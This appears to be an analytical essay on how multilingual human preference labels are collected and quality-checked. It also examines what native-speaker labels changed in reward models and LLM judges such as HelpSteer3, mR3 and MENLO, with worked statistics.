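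When native speakers' preferences really differ, merging their votes into a majority verdict makes the preference look stronger than it is. If 60 per cent of speakers prefer answer A to answer B, a Bradley-Terry model trained on many individual votes would learn a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Majority verdicts from groups of five annotators would favour A 68.3 per cent of the time, and a model trained on them would learn a gap of 0.77. Training on individual votes preserves the size of the split, but the model still gives each answer a single score. It could learn that readers in Lisbon and Recife prefer different answers only if it were given the reader's location.

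Which approach is better depends on the prompt. For questions with a verifiable answer, filtering out disagreement is sensible, and the main risk is that a majority shares the same mistake. For tone, manners and customs, large disagreements are worth examining before discarding them. Some prompts involve both. For example, two Telugu speakers may disagree about an explanation of why a woman's parents pay for her first child's birth, either because one knows more about the custom or because their families follow it differently. Kappa and alpha can't distinguish between these causes, but spoken reasons like those in Pariksha could help an organiser do so.

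## How is quality checked when the organisers cannot read the language?

Annotators can agree without judging the answers themselves, for example if they all pick the longer one or paste every question into the same chatbot. Organisers who cannot read the language therefore need evidence beyond agreement that the annotators know it, read both answers and made up their own minds.

### Proof of fluency

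Often the only evidence is what annotators report about themselves. According to Singh and colleagues, Aya's volunteers stated their own fluency, as did the annotators Cohere paid to correct machine translations for Aya's test set. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how papers from 2018 to 2025 describe their annotators, also relies on reported information. It counts people as native speakers if a paper calls them that, or if their reported ethnicity matches the language. Under the second rule, someone of Korean descent who grew up in São Paulo and can't read Korean would count as a native speaker of Korean.

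Residence is easier to check. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), a study of Wikipedia articles about wars, accepted only residents of Japan as Japanese annotators and only residents of China as Chinese ones. This rule excludes emigrants and admits foreigners who have settled in either country. It also fails if an annotator uses somebody else's account, like the buyers in the black market for accounts that AlgorithmWatch described.

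An official exam is stronger evidence, because an examiner who knows the language has already tested the person. *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions written separately in each language, preferred native speakers as reviewers and required an advanced certificate from anyone else, such as TOPIK level 6 for Korean or JLPT N1 for Japanese. But exams like these exist mainly for languages that many foreigners study. The JLPT also has no writing or speaking part, so it shows that a person can understand Japanese but not that they notice when a sentence sounds translated.

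Organisers can also write their own test. Whitehouse and colleagues built a tool that tested annotators on separate items before they moved on to real ones, and used it to screen more than 1,000 people.

There is little evidence on how often people falsely claim to be fluent. Vendors that run language tests must know how many applicants claim to speak a language and then fail the test, but none seems to have published the figure.

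### Gold items

Organisers who can't read a language need someone who can to provide the correct labels for checking annotators. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one or two native experts per language, who rated a subset of the answers and gave the other annotators feedback specific to their language. An answer or pair of answers whose correct label a trusted expert has already decided is called a gold item. With gold items, organisers can check annotators just by comparing their labels with the expert's.

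Suppose a test has ten pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, and the pass mark is eight. Someone who clicks at random passes 5.5 per cent of the time, because 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of the 1,024 possible outcomes have eight, nine or ten right. The table also shows three annotators who are more capable, and a test twice as long with the same 80 per cent pass mark.

| Share of pairs the annotator judges correctly | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 16 of 20 |
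|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (random clicks) | 5.5 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 65 per cent | 26 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 85 per cent | 82 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 99 per cent | nearly always |

A ten-item test keeps out most random clickers, but their chance of passing rises to about 15 per cent if they are allowed three attempts. The test is worse at excluding people with a weak command of the language, a quarter of whom pass. It also turns away 18 per cent of good annotators, which hardly matters in Spanish, where there are many applicants, but does in a language with only three. If all three judge 85 per cent of pairs correctly, the chance that all of them pass is only 55 per cent.

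The choice of gold items matters as much as their number. For *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), native speakers decided whether texts were inappropriate, and each set of 50 samples included ten gold items that a preliminary judgment had already marked inappropriate. The researchers considered a language's annotations satisfactory if its annotators judged more than 95 per cent of these items inappropriate. Because all the gold items had the same right answer, an annotator who called everything inappropriate would have scored 100 per cent. However, two native speakers labelled every sample and a third settled their disagreements, which would probably have exposed such an annotator.

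The same problem arises with ratings from 1 to 5 if the test accepts answers that are one point off. The average fluency rating in MENLO is 4.01, so an annotator who always clicks 4 would pass without reading anything.

Organisers can make gold items without an expert. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study in English, took four test questions on which annotators had agreed very strongly in an earlier round. An organiser could do this in any language. But items on which everyone agrees are usually easy, so they catch people who don't know the language at all and miss those who know it poorly. If the earlier annotators shared a mistake, the test will also mark correct answers as wrong.

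Relying on one expert risks making that person's taste the standard. MENLO used an expert's ratings as feedback to annotators and in place of the annotators' average in the final label. If the only Swahili expert dislikes Nairobi slang, annotators learn to mark it down, and so does the judge trained on the labels. A second expert who rates the same items independently could reveal this, but some languages had only one. Gold items also work badly where speakers' preferences differ. If 40 per cent of speakers prefer the answer that the expert rejected, a test made of such items excludes many of them for having an ordinary opinion. Gold items are safest for clear faults such as a false date, broken grammar or a reply in the wrong language.

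### Peer review and the Aya Score

Aya had too many languages to train an expert for each, so its volunteers checked one another. They gave new pairs a thumbs up or down before editing them, and rated one another's edits from 1 ("much worse") to 5 ("much better"), with 3 for no noticeable difference. Halfway through the project, the organisers turned these verdicts into a score for the leaderboard:

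Aya Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of pairs the volunteer edited and Q is the average rating of those edits. C is the number of new pairs the volunteer wrote, T is how many of them other people judged, and T₊ is how many of those got a thumbs up. A volunteer with 100 edits rated 4.2 on average, and 50 new pairs of which others judged 20 and approved 15, scores 1.2 × 100 + 0.75 × 50 = 157.5. Edits that make no difference add nothing to the score, so there is no reward for changing a comma. Quantity still counts, since 400 edits with an average rating of 3.3 add as much as 100 edits with an average of 4.2.

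Reviewers were on the same leaderboard as the people they reviewed in their language, and they saw the name of the person whose edit they were rating. In a language with five active volunteers, a reviewer could push a rival down with a low rating, or give a high rating in the hope of getting one back. Hiding the names would have been an easy improvement, though in such a small group people may recognise one another's writing anyway.

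Peer review also requires a second active speaker, which Zulu and Sindhi lacked. Even in other languages, Singh and colleagues can't guarantee that somebody checked every entry. They had 84 "Language Ambassadors", natively fluent volunteers who recruited others and reported problems in the data, but some languages had none.

The contributor whose 3,684 entries contained no request shows how far an error can spread before anyone acts on it. Singh and colleagues cite the case as a reason they needed systematic review. Nobody had to know Somali to find the mistake, because the same person also made it in English. When an annotator works in several languages, organisers can check the entries in a language they know, and a habit such as ignoring the instructions will probably show up there too.

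The score may also have changed what volunteers wrote. Answers grew markedly longer after it was introduced, but Aya's data can't show how much of the growth came from the score, because the guidelines released with it urged volunteers to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Reviewers also approved longer pairs more often. The correlation was weak, at 0.27, so length accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in approval, and longer answers may have been better. Either way, volunteers who want a high score have a reason to write more. Paying annotators by such a score could teach them to prefer long answers, and a reward model trained on their labels would learn the same preference.

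### Reasons in English

In HelpSteer3, by Wang and colleagues, annotators justified each preference in 10 to 50 words of English, which a central team at NVIDIA could read even if nobody on it could read the answers. If an annotator writes that the first answer names the wrong winner of a tournament, an English speaker can look up who won. A reason that fits neither answer, or that an annotator keeps repeating word for word, is a sign of carelessness.

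The multilingual reasons give the organisers less to check, averaging 144 characters compared with 215 in the whole dataset. The guidelines also prescribe an opening, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", which takes up about 40 to 50 characters and leaves roughly 100, or about 16 words, for the actual reason. When Wang and colleagues searched the reasons for typical words, 42 per cent of the multilingual ones contained a word about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and 22 per cent contained one about length. Their lists have no words for politeness, dialect or natural phrasing, so the search can't show how often these decided a preference. "Response 2 sounds translated" may be the most valuable remark a native speaker can make, but organisers who can't read the language have to take it on trust.

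The main drawback of this method is that only bilingual people can take part. Other projects require English for similar reasons. *XToM* (2025), a multilingual test of whether models understand what people believe and intend, required its native speakers to have an English certificate such as TOEFL or IELTS. *Framing War Across Languages* required all annotators to be proficient in English because the material they judged included English labels. The requirement made sense in both studies because they compared texts across languages, but a person judging two Vietnamese answers to a Vietnamese question doesn't need English to make the judgment.

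In many countries, people who write good English are younger, more educated and more urban than other speakers of their language. They also read a lot of English, so they may be less bothered by sentences that copy English constructions, which is one of the faults that native labels are supposed to catch. They lose little when a model answers in English. HelpSteer3's guidelines tell annotators to assume that users are fluent in English, which may have seemed natural to annotators who could write the required reasons in English. I know of no study that measures how much bilingual and monolingual annotators differ in their preferences.

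Annotators could instead write their reasons in their own language, and a program could translate them for the central team. The translation would lose some detail, but a second native speaker could read the original and also see how well the annotator writes. In Pariksha, annotators recorded their reasons aloud, which also let an organiser hear whether they spoke the language.

### Labels from a chatbot

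Several programmes, including HelpSteer3 and *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, forbid annotators from using language models. Wang and colleagues report that both of HelpSteer3's vendors took "several measures" to enforce the ban, but do not say what the measures were. Both programmes allow search engines, which show AI-written summaries above many results, so the ban is now harder to follow.

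*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that they attributed to a language model. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years of experience. The survey team takes this as a sign that the others overlooked such answers, though experienced researchers have also run more studies. Nine respondents had used AI to fill in the survey. The paper also cites earlier work on how many crowdworkers use language models. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30 to 40 per cent used them to write text, and in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34 per cent of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

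All of these figures concern written text, whereas a preference label is only a click. Copying a chatbot's verdict is easier than copying its prose and leaves no writing style to recognise, so preference annotators might use chatbots more often. They might also use them less often, because clicking is so quick that a chatbot saves little time. Annotators who can barely read the language have the most to gain from using one.

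Researchers rely on weak signs to detect workers' use of AI. Of the 44 researchers, 28 had noticed a typical AI style and 28 had noticed unusually fast work, while only five used detection software, which is unreliable. Fourteen had seen very similar answers from different workers, and 19 had noticed fluent or generic prose. HelpSteer3's rules for written reasons practically require such prose, so an honest annotator who follows them will look suspicious. The reasons must contain no grammatical mistakes or first-person statements, and they must all start in the same way.

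The rules also give honest annotators a reason to break the ban. A Polish annotator with shaky English may read both answers carefully, decide, and then have a chatbot phrase the reason. The label is valid even though a model wrote the explanation. More than half of the 44 researchers excluded answers that they thought a model had written, and 17 blocked the workers. An organiser who blocks someone on suspicion may lose one of very few annotators in a small language.

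Copying verdicts from a chatbot also raises agreement between annotators, so the usual statistics make the copied labels look more reliable. If a third of annotators copy from the same chatbot and five people judge each pair, at least three of the five will be copying on about 21 per cent of pairs. On those pairs, a filter that keeps the three labels closest to each other would usually keep the chatbot's.

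Gold items can catch annotators who copy a chatbot's answers if the chatbot gets those items wrong. In the tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched the human verdict (first answer better, second better, or tie) on 59 per cent of MENLO's test pairs. An annotator who copied its verdicts would have about a 15 per cent chance of getting at least eight out of ten right on a test drawn from those pairs. But real gold items tend to be clear cases, on which models do better, and newer models probably do better on both kinds of item. To catch copying, organisers should therefore choose items on which the native expert and current chatbots disagree, and replace them whenever a better chatbot appears.

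### Checks that need no reader

Timing is the simplest check a computer can run in any language. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of speech models, kept the annotation page open for at least as long as the recordings lasted. The equivalent for text is a minimum reading time. A minimum time stops people from rushing, but not from leaving the page open while they do something else.

Pariksha shows annotators the same pair twice with the answers swapped, which exposes anyone who always clicks on the left. It doesn't expose someone who always picks the longer answer, because that person is consistent. Repeated items measure whether annotators choose consistently, which they can do without reading the language.

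A script can also look for contradictions within one person's work. HelpSteer3's guidelines let an annotator call an answer "slightly better" only if the two helpfulness ratings differ by at most one point, so a script can flag someone who rates two answers 2 and 4 and then chooses that verdict. The *MTalk-Bench* team used a script to flag annotations that conflicted with the instructions. For *TukaBench* (2026), which tests whether prompts in African languages can make models produce harmful answers, the organisers checked ten random prompts from each batch. They looked for unfinished work, which such checks find more easily than wrong work: missing corrections, missing cultural adaptations, and empty lists of translation errors where errors clearly existed.

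Organisers can also compare each annotator with a group without reading the language, but this requires several annotators per language. *Framing War Across Languages* used three per language and dropped anyone whose rate was more than one standard deviation from the group's average. If three rates differ at all, one of them is always at least one standard deviation from the average, so being dropped under this rule is weak evidence of poor work.

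Language detection software can find entries filed under the wrong language. This could have helped Aya, whose website had no way to move a misfiled entry, and Singh and colleagues expect that some remain. The software could also produce gold items, which are test items with known answers, with very little work. HelpSteer3's annotators had to tick a box if an answer was not in the language of the prompt, so an English answer that the software finds under a Korean prompt can be used to check whether annotators tick the box. Language detection is less reliable for short texts and for closely related varieties such as Malay and Indonesian, or Brazilian and European Portuguese.

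### Translation and model audits

An organiser can also read a translation of the material. Every question and answer in *MSQA* comes with a Chinese translation and the source of the fact, so staff who read Chinese can compare the translation with the source. This works well for facts, since a wrong year in a Turkish answer is still wrong in the Chinese translation.

Translation is a poor way to check how an answer is written. Portuguese *você* and *tu*, for example, both become "you" in English. Translation programs also tend to correct errors, so a Hindi sentence with the wrong gender endings turns into a normal English one. An organiser who compares two such answers in English may see no reason for the annotator's preference and overrule a good label.

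The last option is to let a language model check the labels. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), which has data in Arabic and English, built its preference pairs from experts' judgments of model answers. Team members reviewed the answers, and then Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, assessed them for helpfulness, clarity, coherence and completeness. This does little harm as an extra check after human review, and a model will detect an answer that breaks off halfway. The *TukaBench* team relied more heavily on software. One program scored the machine translations before annotators saw them. Another compared two annotators' corrections of the same 50 prompts per language and flagged pairs that scored below 0.5 for review.

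Auditing labels with a model is a problem when the labels are supposed to teach models something they don't know. Suppose native speakers label 90 per cent of pairs correctly, the auditing model is right on 75 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 30 per cent of pairs, and the native speaker is right in three quarters of those cases. If the organiser deletes all the disagreements, the share of correct labels rises from 90 to 96 per cent. But the deleted pairs include every one that the speaker got right and the model got wrong, 22.5 per cent of the total, and those were the most useful for training. The strong judge that filtered Arena's votes for *mR3* had the same effect to the extent that it was wrong.

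Using a model to audit labels does the most damage in languages the model handles badly. If the model is right on only 60 per cent of pairs, it disputes 42 per cent of the labels, and six out of seven disputed labels are correct. An organiser who compared languages by the share of labels disputed would wrongly conclude that the annotators are worst in the languages the model handles worst.

Disagreement with a model still helps organisers decide which labels a second native speaker should check. In the first example, the second speaker would re-read 30 per cent of the pairs and find three quarters of all the wrong labels. They would miss the remaining quarter, on which the annotator and the model made the same mistake. In the second example, the speaker would re-read 42 per cent of the pairs and find only 60 per cent of the wrong labels.

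## What did the labels change in reward models and judges?

The most direct test of what a set of labels contributes is to train one reward model with it and another without it, then compare how often each scores the better of two answers higher. NVIDIA came close to this experiment with HelpSteer3, but its two reward models differ in more than the language of their labels.

### Two reward models from one base

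Wang and colleagues started both reward models from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one on the 8,063 multilingual pairs alone and the other on the 32,413 English pairs in the general, science and programming parts. They then tested both on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. For its chat items, GPT-4o wrote a good answer, and the benchmark's makers made the bad one by adding an error to it, sometimes by changing a single word. JudgeBench pairs correct answers with incorrect ones on general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming.

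The model trained on multilingual labels scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench, against 79.9 for the model trained on English labels, but on JudgeBench it scored 69.4 per cent against 73.7. Its RM-Bench lead comes from chat (86.2 against 75.4) and safety (94.1 against 90.4), while in mathematics and code it scored 2 to 3 points lower. The JudgeBench gap is less certain than it looks. The published percentages fit a test of 350 pairs, so the model trained on English labels gave 15 more correct verdicts. If exactly one of the two models was right on 80 of the pairs, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9 correct verdicts.

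Llama 3.3 70B did better when trained on either set of labels than on other recent data. It scored 73.6 on RM-Bench and 64.9 on JudgeBench after training on Skywork-Preference, and 76.3 and 66.9 after training on INF-ORM-Preference. These two are English collections that combine existing datasets, some labelled by people and some by language models.

### Length and formatting

RM-Bench contains three versions of each answer: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. In an easy pair, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, so a reward model can rank the pair correctly just by giving long answers higher scores. In a hard pair, the wrong answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one.

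On easy pairs, accuracy was 92.1 per cent with English labels and 86.5 with multilingual labels. On hard pairs it was 71.1 and 80.0, respectively. On the remaining pairs the two models were almost level, at 85.7 and 85.4.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of length alone. When both answers were short, the model trained on English labels picked the correct one 84.6 per cent of the time and the model trained on multilingual labels 84.7 per cent. When only the wrong answer was long, accuracy fell by 24.8 points to 59.8 with English labels and by 6.4 points to 78.3 with multilingual labels. Formatting the long wrong answer as well lowered accuracy to 54.9 and 76.7. Formatting mattered less than length. When both answers were long and only the wrong one was formatted, accuracy fell by 7.5 points with English labels and 4.0 with multilingual labels.

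A rough way to compare these drops on a common scale is to assume that the difference in score between the correct and the wrong answer follows a bell curve across items. An accuracy of 84.6 per cent then corresponds to an average difference of 1.02 standard deviations, and 59.8 per cent to 0.25. With English labels, making the wrong answer longer therefore cancels about three quarters of the correct answer's average advantage, compared with about a quarter with multilingual labels.

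The multilingual labels made the reward model's scores depend less on length. They did not make it better at finding errors, since it did only as well as the model trained on English labels when style didn't indicate the better answer. Depending less on length isn't always an advantage, because a longer answer is often more complete, and the model trained on English labels was more accurate on easy pairs. The length bias becomes a problem when another model is trained against the scores, because that model can raise its score more easily by adding words than by getting facts right.

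### What else differed between the labels

The two sets of labels differ in more than language. They came from different vendors, Scale AI for English and Translated for the other languages. The multilingual part is a quarter of the size of the English parts, and it has more hedged labels, older prompts than the general and science parts, and shorter answers. Wang and colleagues look for an explanation in how the data are distributed within each part. They also trained the same 70B model on several other selections of labels, which helps rule out some possible explanations. The pair counts in the table include ties, which they left out of training.

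| Labels used for training | Pairs | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| General, science and programming | 32,413 | 92.1 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| General only | 18,638 | 90.4 | 67.5 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Science only | 4,918 | 90.6 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Programming only | 8,857 | 94.0 | 52.2 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
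| HelpSteer2-Preference (English) | 9,125 | 91.0 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| All of HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | 89.4 | 71.9 | 78.5 | 68.9 |

The number of pairs can't be the cause, because training on the science part, which is smaller than the multilingual one, still produced the usual gap of about 20 points between easy and hard pairs. Older prompts and hedged labels are not enough to explain it either, since HelpSteer2-Preference shares both with the multilingual part but has a gap of over 26 points.

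That leaves the vendor and the languages themselves, which the published runs can't separate. Some evidence suggests that Translated's annotators cared less about length. In the general part, 31 per cent of written reasons contain a word about length, compared with 22 per cent in the multilingual part. Multilingual reasons are shorter, so they mention everything less often, but the share with a word about correctness fell much less, from 49 to 42 per cent. The languages could also matter directly. A weak model may make more language mistakes the more it writes in Polish or Indonesian, which would give annotators a reason to mark down long answers. Readers of English rarely have that reason.

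The programming labels show that a reward model learns the criteria its annotators are told to use. NVIDIA told the programming annotators to check whether code had enough comments and followed an established style. The reward model trained only on their labels scored 52.2 per cent on hard pairs, close to chance. It also did badly on the programming questions in both benchmarks, where only the correctness of the code counts.

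The model trained on all of HelpSteer3 scored lower on both benchmarks than either of the two main models. Its accuracy on hard pairs, 71.9, is close to that of the model trained on the English labels alone. The multilingual part makes up a fifth of the pairs, too little to counteract the preference for longer responses in the rest. Adding a few thousand labels from native speakers to a large English collection may therefore have little effect.

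NVIDIA's generative reward models were less sensitive to the choice of labels. Multilingual labels gave 84.2 on RM-Bench and 72.3 on JudgeBench, and English labels gave 82.8 and 73.4. Training on all the labels gave 82.7 and 75.1, the highest JudgeBench score of the three, so these models could make better use of the mixture. Training the multilingual model took 1,304 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with 6 hours for the version that outputs only a number. Wang and colleagues first tried to train a generative model from Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 53.4 on JudgeBench, and then switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason.

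### Tests in other languages

RM-Bench and JudgeBench are both in English. They show that labels on Chinese, Korean and French answers changed how a reward model scores English answers, but they can't show whether it judges answers in those three languages any better.

The tests in *mR3* come closer to answering this. *mR3* compares two of NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter generative judges, one trained on English labels and one listed with about 40,500 pairs, which is all of HelpSteer3. The four tests are M-RewardBench, its English original RewardBench, MM-Eval (18 languages) and IndoPref, the only one in which native speakers chose the preferred answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent and also includes a model from OpenAI and three models based on Qwen3-14B.

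| Judge | M-RewardBench, 23 languages | RewardBench, English | MM-Eval, 18 languages | IndoPref, Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA 49B, English labels | 88.3 | 88.7 | 75.5 | 69.6 |
| NVIDIA 49B, all of HelpSteer3 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 76.3 | 68.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, not trained further | 89.1 | 90.3 | 85.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, not trained further | 88.5 | 89.7 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
| R3, Qwen3-14B with English data | 88.1 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 72.7 |
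| mR3, Qwen3-14B with data in 72 languages | 89.2 | 90.8 | 86.1 | 74.1 |

Adding the multilingual labels raised the scores of NVIDIA's judge by 0.8 points on each of the two multilingual tests and by 0.9 points in English, so these figures don't show a gain specific to other languages. The judge trained with these labels also had more training data, which could explain all three gains. Its accuracy on IndoPref was 1.2 points lower, which could be chance because the IndoPref pairs share only 522 prompts. A large gain there was unlikely anyway, because HelpSteer3 has only about 170 Indonesian pairs.

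The choice of base model mattered more than the labels. Without further training, Qwen3-14B beat NVIDIA's multilingual judge, which is more than three times its size, by 8 points on MM-Eval and nearly 5 on IndoPref.

### What the human labels do in mR3

*mR3* began with more than three million examples in 125 languages. Two of its six sources, Arena votes and HelpSteer3, contain human preferences. The other four cover general knowledge, programming, mathematics and safety, and in most of them each question has a fixed right answer. GPT-4.1 wrote scoring instructions for the sources that had none.

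The researchers filtered every example as they had the Arena votes, keeping only those for which GPT-OSS-120B reached the recorded verdict. From the remaining 441,199, they selected 100,000 in 72 languages. They then trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, starting with the easiest examples.

This procedure uses human labels only to decide which pieces of the teacher's reasoning enter the judge's training data. HelpSteer3 therefore loses the pairs on which its annotators and the teacher disagreed, as Arena did.

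Training improved the mR3 judges. Averaged over the four tests, the 14B version rose from 83.9 to 85.0 and the 4B version from 80.4 to 83.0. The best mR3 model leads NVIDIA's multilingual judge by 4.2 points, but Qwen3-14B already led by 3.1 before this training.

A comparison with R3, a predecessor trained only on English data, suggests that the additional languages helped mR3. The 14B version of R3 gained 1.3 points on the English test and lost 0.3 to 0.6 on the other three, whereas mR3 gained on all four. However, that version of R3 was trained on about 4,000 examples and mR3 on 100,000, so the amount of data may also have contributed.

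It is hard to tell from these results how much the human labels helped, because the gain reflects all six sources together. The 14B model improved most on RTP-LX, a safety test, rising from 78.4 to 90.2 in 27 languages. The training data include a large set of safety examples but few preferences relevant to this test. On IndoPref, where native preferences should help most, the 14B model gained only 0.9 points. The 4B model, the smallest, gained 3.4 points there, perhaps because human preferences helped it or because it had more to learn from the teacher.

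Native speakers rated mR3's reasoning higher than that of the untrained Qwen3-14B. Twenty annotators in 12 languages scored reasoning that both models wrote in the annotators' own languages, using a scale from 1 to 3. Factual correctness averaged 2.78 for mR3 and 2.06 for Qwen3, and logical coherence averaged 2.67 and 2.05. An organiser could have native speakers use such explanations to check a judge's verdicts. However, the judges were still most accurate when they received English instructions and reasoned in English.

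### How MENLO rewards a judge

MENLO tests the effect of native labels more directly, since native speakers of each variety rated both the training answers and the test answers. Whitehouse and colleagues trained two judges on about 4,440 pairs and set aside 1,766 pairs for testing. The judges were Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers, and Llama 4 Scout, a larger one that normally doesn't. Each judge was trained on every pair in both orders so that it would not learn to favour the answer shown first.

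The points that a judge earns and loses for grading answers A and B add up to

R = m(A) + m(B) + p − f − 0.2 × e

Here m is one point for an exact grade or half a point for a near miss, and p is one point for the right order, including a correct tie. The penalties f and e are for missing grades and broken formatting, respectively. A judge earns nothing for a grade whether it is off by two or by four, whereas NVIDIA's generative models lose one more point for each grade they are off.

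The half point for near misses does harm on its own because it can encourage a judge to declare ties. Suppose a judge considers 3, 4 and 5 equally likely to be the annotators' score for each of two answers. Writing 4 earns (0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67 on average, while writing 5 earns (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. The judge therefore does best by giving both answers a 4, which is a tie. After Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with m alone, it picked the right outcome (A better, B better or tie) for 51.5 per cent of test pairs, down from 57.1 per cent before training.

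The term p discourages the safe choice, because a judge that always gives both answers a 4 loses a point whenever the annotators preferred one of them. With p and the half points, Qwen3-4B reached 60.0 per cent. With p and points only for exact grades, it reached 60.5 per cent but matched the grades less well.

### What training on native ratings changed

This outcome measure, which the paper calls preference accuracy, rose from 57.1 to 60.0 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 56.3 to 62.6 for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on these ratings, scored 59.2. On 1,766 pairs, a single score has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. Scout's gain is well above that margin and Qwen's is slightly above it. Scout's lead over GPT-4.1 is probably real, but Qwen's lead of 0.8 points, or 14 pairs, is within the margin of error.

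The training method mattered as much as the labels. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained the judges to output the human grades directly, without reasoning. Scout reached 60.1 per cent this way, but Qwen fell to 53.7 per cent. These models tended to copy the placeholder text from the instructions instead of writing an analysis.

Showing a judge both answers at once, which needs no labels, helped far more than training did. GPT-4.1 ordered 41.7 per cent of pairs correctly when it graded one answer at a time and 59.2 per cent when it saw both together. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40.5 and 57.1 per cent.

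Whitehouse and colleagues describe their best judge as on a par with human annotators, but the evidence for this is weak. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 between the judge and the human ratings, compared with 0.84 among the annotators themselves. GPT-4o, without training and grading one answer at a time, also reaches 0.84. But it matched the exact human grade on only 36 per cent of answers and ordered only 43 per cent of pairs correctly, so a judge can have an alpha that high and still get most pairs wrong.

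The gains were uneven across the four qualities. Training on all of them together gave Qwen3-4B the following results:

| Quality | Test pairs | Before training | After training | Change in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised tone | 453 | 60.5 | 67.5 | +32 |
| Fluency | 499 | 55.9 | 61.9 | +30 |
| Tone | 446 | 66.8 | 67.7 | +4 |
| Localised factuality | 368 | 42.9 | 38.9 | −15 |

Native ratings improved the judge most on fluency and localised tone, where one would expect them to be needed. The judge got worse on localised factuality, though the drop is small enough to be chance. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained a separate judge on factuality alone, its score stayed at 42.1, compared with 37.8 for GPT-4.1.

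When annotators prefer one answer about a Helsingborg food stand, the label records their preference but not which fact in the other answer was false. A judge that doesn't know the town can't identify the false fact from the text, and learning facts about Helsingborg won't help it with questions about other towns. More labels of this kind would probably help little. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving judges access to search or other tools.

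### Would English ratings have been enough?

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on MENLO's English ratings alone and tested it on all 47 varieties. Its preference accuracy was 56.5 per cent, slightly below the 57.1 per cent it reached without this training. They conclude that English-only training does not generalise.

The American, Australian, British and Indian English test sets contain 148 pairs in total. The untrained judge got 68 of them right, the judge trained on English got 74, and the judge trained on all varieties got 68. On the 1,618 pairs in other languages, the untrained judge was right 58.2 per cent of the time, the judge trained on English 57.0 per cent, and the judge trained on all varieties 61.3 per cent. The entire gain from training on all varieties therefore came in languages other than English, which is the clearest sign in any of these projects that native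 labels improve judging in the languages they cover.

This experiment has the same flaw as NVIDIA's, because the amount of data changed along with the language. Four of the 47 varieties provide roughly 400 training pairs, a tenth of the full set. Training on 400 pairs spread over all varieties would show whether the judge needed other languages or just more examples. By contrast, a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, cited by Whitehouse and colleagues, found that English reward models transferred strongly to other languages on M-RewardBench. The two findings are compatible, since M-RewardBench consists of translated items with English labels, whereas MENLO tests tone and local knowledge.

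### What can be said about a single language?

After training, Qwen3-4B's preference accuracy ranged from 82.1 per cent in Turkish to 37.9 in Bengali. It is tempting to read this as a list of the languages that the judge knows well and badly. But 1,766 test pairs divided among 47 varieties leave about 38 for each. At an accuracy of 60 per cent, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 38) = 0.156

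or about 16 points either way. The Turkish figure stands for 32 correct pairs out of 39, and the Bengali one for 11 out of 29.

Even if the judge were equally good in every variety, chance would typically produce a gap of about 35 points between the highest and lowest of 47 such scores. The observed gap is 44 points, so part of the difference between Turkish and Bengali is probably real, but much of it comes from picking the two extremes.

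The scores vary more than chance would produce. Twelve varieties lie outside the margin of error around the average of 60, where two or three would be expected if the judge were equally accurate in all of them. Turkish, Taiwanese Chinese, Indonesian, Czech, Romanian and Korean are above it. Bengali, Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters, Australian English, American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Danish are below it. The 47 scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8, which leaves true differences with a standard deviation of about 9. On that basis, the best guess for the judge's real accuracy is about 73 per cent in Turkish and 48 per cent in Bengali.

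These differences seem more likely to come from the pairs than from the judge's ability in each language. American and Australian English are near the bottom, even though no model was pretrained on less English than Romanian. Most of the ranking also existed before training, when Qwen3-4B scored 71.8 in Turkish and 41.4 in Bengali. If annotators in one variety gave many pairs equal or nearly equal ratings, the judge has more chances to get the order wrong, regardless of its ability in the language.

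Changes within a single language are just as hard to interpret. Whitehouse and colleagues report that training lowered preference accuracy by 15.4 points in European Spanish and raised it by 2.6 in Mexican Spanish, and they take this as a sign that the dataset captures differences between varieties. With 39 pairs in each variety, the judge got six fewer right in European Spanish and one more right in Mexican Spanish. If training flipped the judge's result between right and wrong on a dozen of the 39 pairs, chance alone would often produce a net change of three or four.

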